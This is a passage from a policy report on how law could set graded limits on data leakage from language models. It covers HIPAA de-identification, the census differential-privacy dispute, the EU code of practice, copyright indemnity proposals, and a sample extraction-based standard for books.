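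For private details such as phone numbers, leakage should be judged by exact matches rather than by an average over many people. Before training, differential privacy (DP) with a person as the unit fits best, because it limits what any method could reveal about that person. When the developer can't tell which records concern whom, the next best measure is the chance of disclosure from prompts a stranger could write, added up over the expected number of queries. DP also fits best when the secret is that someone's record was in the data, because ε limits that inference.

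For hazardous knowledge, the gain in confidence proposed by Glukhov and colleagues fits best because it includes what a reader can infer from several individually harmless replies. It doesn't measure practical ability, so it can supplement a test of the model's capabilities but not replace one.

Some cases are handled well by none of these definitions. Suppose thousands of people discuss a private woman's illness online, each in their own words, and a chatbot tells anyone who asks. Extraction tests find no fixed text, and DP gives no useful limit because so many records contain the fact. The EDPB's conditions would flag the disclosure, but they would also flag a president's birthday. Glukhov and colleagues' measure could register the disclosure only if someone had listed the question in advance, which nobody can do for every private fact about everyone.

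A novel that has inspired a lot of fan fiction raises a similar difficulty. If the model retells a scene from the novel in new words, it may have learned the scene from the novel, the fan fiction or both. Cohen's clean-room guarantee would require the developer to find every derivative in the training data and keep at most one of them. If the developer did not do this, a jury could still compare the retelling with the novel, but no one could use an existing measure to predict before release how often the model would produce something the jury would call a copy.

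## Writing graded measures into law and policy

Some laws and official guidelines already treat disclosure as a matter of degree. Most concern published records rather than trained models, but they show how officials choose a number, or avoid choosing one, and what happens when people object.

### Patient records and clinical trials

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, does not restrict patient data once a hospital or insurer has de-identified it in one of two ways. Under the safe harbor route, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and every part of a date except the year, and must not know of a way to identify patients from what remains. Under the other route, a statistical expert finds that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying someone is "very small", and documents the analysis.

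The Department of Health and Human Services wrote the list so that organisations without statistical expertise could follow it, and offered the expert route to those that need to keep more detail. The department doesn't put a number on "very small" because the risk depends on the data and the recipient, so two experts can disagree about the same records. The list gives more consistent results, but in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), the law professor Paul Ohm argues that no list of identifiers can be complete, because almost any fact can help identify someone when combined with others. For example, the list doesn't include diagnoses, although a rare combination of them may point to one patient.

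The European Medicines Agency, which publishes clinical reports that drug companies submit, recommends in its guidance that the chance of re-identifying a trial participant be no higher than 0.09. The figure comes from a convention among health agencies of not publishing counts for groups smaller than 11. Someone who knows that a patient is one of 11 people with the same recorded characteristics has a one-in-11 chance, or about 0.09, of picking the right record.

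The limit therefore rests more on custom than on any finding that a 9% risk is acceptable. It also covers only the risk of matching people to records. Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that if everyone in such a group has the same disease, an observer learns a patient's diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. Because the limit amounts to k-anonymity with k = 11, Cohen and Nissim's objections apply to it too.

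A regulator couldn't simply reuse the 0.09 threshold for language models, because prompting a chatbot repeatedly raises the chance of extraction, while rereading a published table doesn't improve anyone's chance of picking the right record. A phone number with a 0.09 probability of being extracted per attempt has a 95% chance of appearing within 32 attempts.

In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, for judging developers' claims about differential privacy (DP). The guidelines arrange the questions in a pyramid. At the top are ε and the unit of privacy, which together determine how strong the guarantee is. Below them is whether the algorithm and software provide that guarantee, and at the base is who can see the raw data. NIST also lists common mistakes, which it calls privacy hazards. The guidelines help a buyer or regulator ask the right questions,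 but they aren't binding and set no legal maximum for ε.

### The census dispute

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the results of the 2020 census. It added random noise to most of the published counts, though not to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

Comparing exact statistics can reveal individual answers. Suppose one table shows that 7 of a block's 20 residents rent their homes, and another shows that 6 of its 19 residents under 85 do. Subtracting one from the other reveals that the only resident aged 85 or over is a renter. If each count might be off by one or two, the subtraction no longer proves that this resident rents.

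From 1990 to 2010, the U.S. Census Bureau relied mainly on swapping attributes between records. It then found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. According to the privacy group EPIC (2021), the Bureau showed that such attacks could identify tens of millions of people.

In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines says the Census Bureau chose differential privacy because it preserved the most accuracy among the options that stopped these attacks. He says the Bureau set the parameters to keep the data useful at an acceptable level of protection, not to provide a strong provable guarantee. For the population counts used in redistricting, ε was 17.14, which makes the factor e^ε about 28 million. A guarantee that loose rules out very little in the worst case, so the argument for the method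 rested mostly on how well the noise stopped known attacks.

Opponents objected to the loss of accuracy. Columbia Gorge News quotes Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, who wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction". Alabama sued in March 2021 with the support of 16 other states, but dropped the case after a court refused to block the method. Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, filed a similar suit in September 2025.

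The court dismissed that suit in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and dismissed a new complaint in July for lack of standing, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the dismissal. The questions in the motion concern standing, timing and imputation (estimating missing answers statistically), so the case may end without a ruling on DP.

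The government has abandoned the method anyway. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans "noise infusion" in all new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead coarsen the data, for example by rounding counts or grouping ages, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) notes that the order gave no reason for the change. In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explained that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust.

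The ban also rules out older methods, including swapping, that were at the core of dozens of data releases over three decades, according to a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Statistics already published can stay as they are. The Bureau plans to release a trial version of its new methods for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish converting the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029.

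Desfontaines argues that coarsening and suppression work only when the statistics are few and already coarse. For detailed tables about small groups, he expects them either to destroy most of the data's value or to leave it open to attack. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users likewise predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. The Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups. The critics therefore seem right about the direction of the trade-off, but nobody can measure its size until the Bureau settles on new methods.

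The order restricts methods but sets no limit on leakage. The Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality is unchanged, so it has to meet the same unquantified standard with fewer methods. The dispute also suggests that graded measures have a political disadvantage. Swapping distorted the data too, but DP made the errors much more visible, which gave opponents something specific to attack.

### The EU code of practice

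The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives them one way to show that they do. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also commit to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, to warning users against such uses in the documentation.

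The code specifies no extraction probability, query budget or number of matching words. A developer could measure near-verbatim extraction to show that its safeguards are adequate, but the code doesn't define an adequate result. For personal data, the EDPB's test requires an "insignificant" likelihood but doesn't define how low that is. None of the rules described here sets a numerical limit on leakage from a trained model.

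### Seven choices

Anyone drafting such a limit has to make seven choices:

1. The quantity to measure, such as the probability of extracting a passage or the help a model gives a beginner with a dangerous procedure.
2. The unit to which the limit applies, such as a passage, a book, a record or a person.
3. The assumed attacker, including what they already know, whether they have the weights and how many attempts they can make.
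4. The test procedure, including the prompts, the decoding method, the matched controls and the treatment of statistical error.
5. The tester, and the access they get to the weights and training data.
6. The cut-offs.
7. The consequences of falling on either side of each cut-off.

The order is important because a cut-off such as 0.1% means nothing until the drafters have settled the first four choices.

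Small differences in the test procedure can decide whether a model meets a legal limit. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) demonstrate Meta's software for auditing models. They trained image classifiers on random halves of a standard set of photographs and tried two versions of the same membership inference attack. The stronger version compares the target model with other models trained both with and without each photograph, and it gave a measured ε of 2.37. The other version needs less computation because it uses only models trained without the photograph, and it gave 1.11. If the law capped measured ε at 2, the model would fail under the first version and pass under the second.

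The measured leakage also depends on how statistical error is treated. Melis and colleagues take the upper end of a 95% confidence interval as the measured ε. For one version of a different attack, the interval ran from −0.75 to 1.76. Since ε can't be negative, a regulator who used the lower end would conclude that this attack had demonstrated no leakage.

Developers can test their models at the lowest cost because they already have the weights and the training data, but they want to pass. Outsiders extracted passages from VaultGemma after Google's test had found no memorization. Superficial fixes would be less likely to satisfy an independent laboratory with access to the weights and a secret set of prompts. The laboratory would need to keep the weights secure and stay independent of the developers who pay for its work.

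### What should follow from a score

A safe harbour protects a developer from penalties if its model scores below a cut-off. This gives developers certainty but no reason to reduce leakage further. A person whose details a compliant model reveals may also go uncompensated. HIPAA's rule about knowledge suggests a partial remedy. A developer that learns its model gives out a particular woman's number could lose its protection in her case until it fixes the problem.

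Under tiered duties, obligations increase with the score, as they do under developers' capability thresholds for hazardous knowledge. Having more thresholds leads to more disputes about which side of a threshold a model is on, but less is at stake in each dispute.

A duty to disclose the scores is less intrusive, and it lets authors, customers and courts apply their own cut-offs. But a public list of the phone numbers that a model readily reveals would help stalkers, so a regulator could publish totals and keep the details confidential.

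Damages that rise with the leakage score are a suitable remedy for lost book sales but not for leaks of hazardous knowledge, because a single disclosure could cause more harm than the developer could pay for.

Conditions on releasing weights are the hardest to judge. Lemley and Cooper see no reason to think that open-weight models are more problematic merely because of how developers distribute them. Their argument is persuasive for a novel that anyone can borrow from a library, but less so for private details or dangerous procedures, because no one can block a leak in copies already downloaded. A regulator could reasonably require a model to withstand a much larger query budget before its developer releases the weights.

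### Cohen's indemnity

Copyright infringement generally doesn't require intent, so someone who unknowingly publishes a passage that a chatbot copied from a novel may be liable. Cohen considers this unjust, and also ineffective because users can't avoid copying they have no way to detect. He proposes that the model's provider pay for the infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data.

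His clean-room theory would assign blame more precisely. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, the provider is at fault when more than one training item derives from the work, and the user is at fault when her own conduct made copying likely. But nobody can verify whether the user's conduct made copying likely, so the indemnity depends only on whether more than one training item derives from the work. Experts for both sides could search the training data and testify about what they found.

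Many AI companies already indemnify their users, but with exceptions. OpenAI's terms, as Cohen read them in June 2025, excluded output that the user had modified or combined with other companies' products. Applying such exceptions can require reconstructing how the user made the work. Cohen's rule would avoid this and let a provider decide how much to spend on cleaning its data to reduce its risk of liability. A provider could also buy data from suppliers that accept the liability.

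Cohen doesn't say how many appearances are too many, although his theorem allows only one. The group privacy formula can set a limit for a given risk tolerance. Suppose a careful user has a one-in-a-billion chance of copying a certain book from a model that never saw it, and society will tolerate a risk of one in 1,000. If δ is negligible, the book can appear in up to six records at ε = 2 per record, two at ε = 5 and one at ε = 8.

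Without differential privacy, the count is a much weaker guide, because a model can memorize a work that it saw only once. The user would then have to pay for copying that the model caused. Counting is also hard, because the experts would have to make legal judgments about which items derive from the work.

The opposite error is also possible. Because the policy places no restrictions on users, someone could paste in a chapter of a popular novel, ask the chatbot to repeat it and publish the result, and the provider would have to pay the author. An exception for text that the user supplied would fix this but make the rule more complicated. Even so, the proposal seems useful as a contract term for providers that train with DP. It determines which of two parties pays the author, so nobody has to decide whether the weights are a copy.

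### Liability for outputs only

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will ask how easily someone can extract a work from a model's weights, but they would prefer a rule based only on the model's outputs. Under the US statute, an object is a copy if the work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" from it. Ideally, they say, Congress would delete the word "reproduced", so that copyright covered only copies that reach people. They expect this change to exclude models but still cover infringing outputs.

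Deleting one word from the statute might not be enough, because it would still cover objects from which people can perceive a work with the aid of a machine. A lawyer for J. K. Rowling could argue that this describes Llama 3.1 70B, since ordinary software turns its weights into nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel. Congress would probably have to exclude model weights explicitly.

Lemley and Cooper also worry that lobbyists would make the law worse if Congress reopened it. Judges could instead extend the rulings that the brief buffer copies made during streaming aren't fixed. They cite an April 2026 decision of the European Court of Justice that reached a similar result. But they acknowledge that a buffer copy lasts for seconds, while a set of weights can last for years. They rely on the broader principle that an intermediate version nobody can perceive shouldn't count as a copy.

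A rule that applied only to outputs would avoid the main practical problems with treating weights as copies, including liability for merely downloading a model and the difficulty of testing the model against every book in its training data.

The main drawback of treating only outputs as infringing is that the rule is hard to enforce. Authors can't see most chatbot conversations, and someone running a model on their own computer may leave no record. An author may have to pursue many users separately, even though the developer could have prevented the copying more cheaply. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making developers responsible for copies that users didn't deliberately seek. Extraction probabilities would then help a court estimate how many such copies to expect.

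### A sample standard for books

The following standard is an illustration and not a recommendation. It makes the seven choices as follows:

1. The quantity is the share of a book's text that lies in passages the model can reproduce exactly.
2. The unit is one book, divided into 50-token passages, without its quotations from older works.
3. The attacker has the weights and the 50 tokens before each passage, and makes 300 attempts per passage. For a 95% chance of success, the extraction probability has to be about 1% per attempt.
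4. The test calculates these probabilities from the weights, using a fixed sampling method and a matched control.
5. A laboratory that the regulator chooses and the developer pays tests any book whose owner complains.
6. The cut-offs are 1% and 50% of the book.
7. Below 1%, the developer owes nothing. From 1% upwards, it must block the passages in its own products and pay $750 plus the measured share of $29,250, which spreads payments over the normal range of US statutory damages. Above 50%, it also needs a licence to release the weights.

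Cooper and colleagues' measurements for books, which used the same minimum probability of 1%, show how the standard would work. The table omits the adjustment for quotations.

| Model | Book | Share extractable | Payment | Licence needed to release weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | $27,335 | Yes |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | $8,203 | No |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | None | No |
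| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | None | No |

These results look sensible, and the payment distinguishes a quarter of a novel from nearly all of it. But the standard still has a hidden threshold. If every passage of a book had an extraction probability of 0.9%, the book would score zero and its author would receive nothing, even though someone making 300 attempts at any given passage would have a 93% chance of extracting it.

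Because the standard requires an exact match, it would also wrongly count a passage as safe when the model usually reproduced it with trivial changes, as Llama 2 70B did with one from *The Great Gatsby*. Counting near-verbatim matches would fix this, but each test would take more computation and still wouldn't detect a paraphrase.

The complaint system limits the number of tests but favours authors who can afford to complain. Random checks wouldn't find many of the worst cases. If one book in 500 is heavily memorized, a laboratory that tests 100 random books has only an 18% chance of including one. Testing popular books first would probably find more memorization, but it would do little for a less famous author whose book the model has memorized.

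The payments may also be too small to change what developers do. Even if 1,000 books scored as high as *Harry Potter* did for Llama 1 65B, the total would be about $8.2 million. A large developer might consider paying that cheaper than training the model differently. The licence requirement has no effect on weights that are already public, such as those of Llama 3.1 70B.

The standard would work very poorly for personal data if a regulator simply counted people instead of passages. A model that reliably gave out one woman's phone number would easily pass, because she would be a tiny share of the people in its training data.
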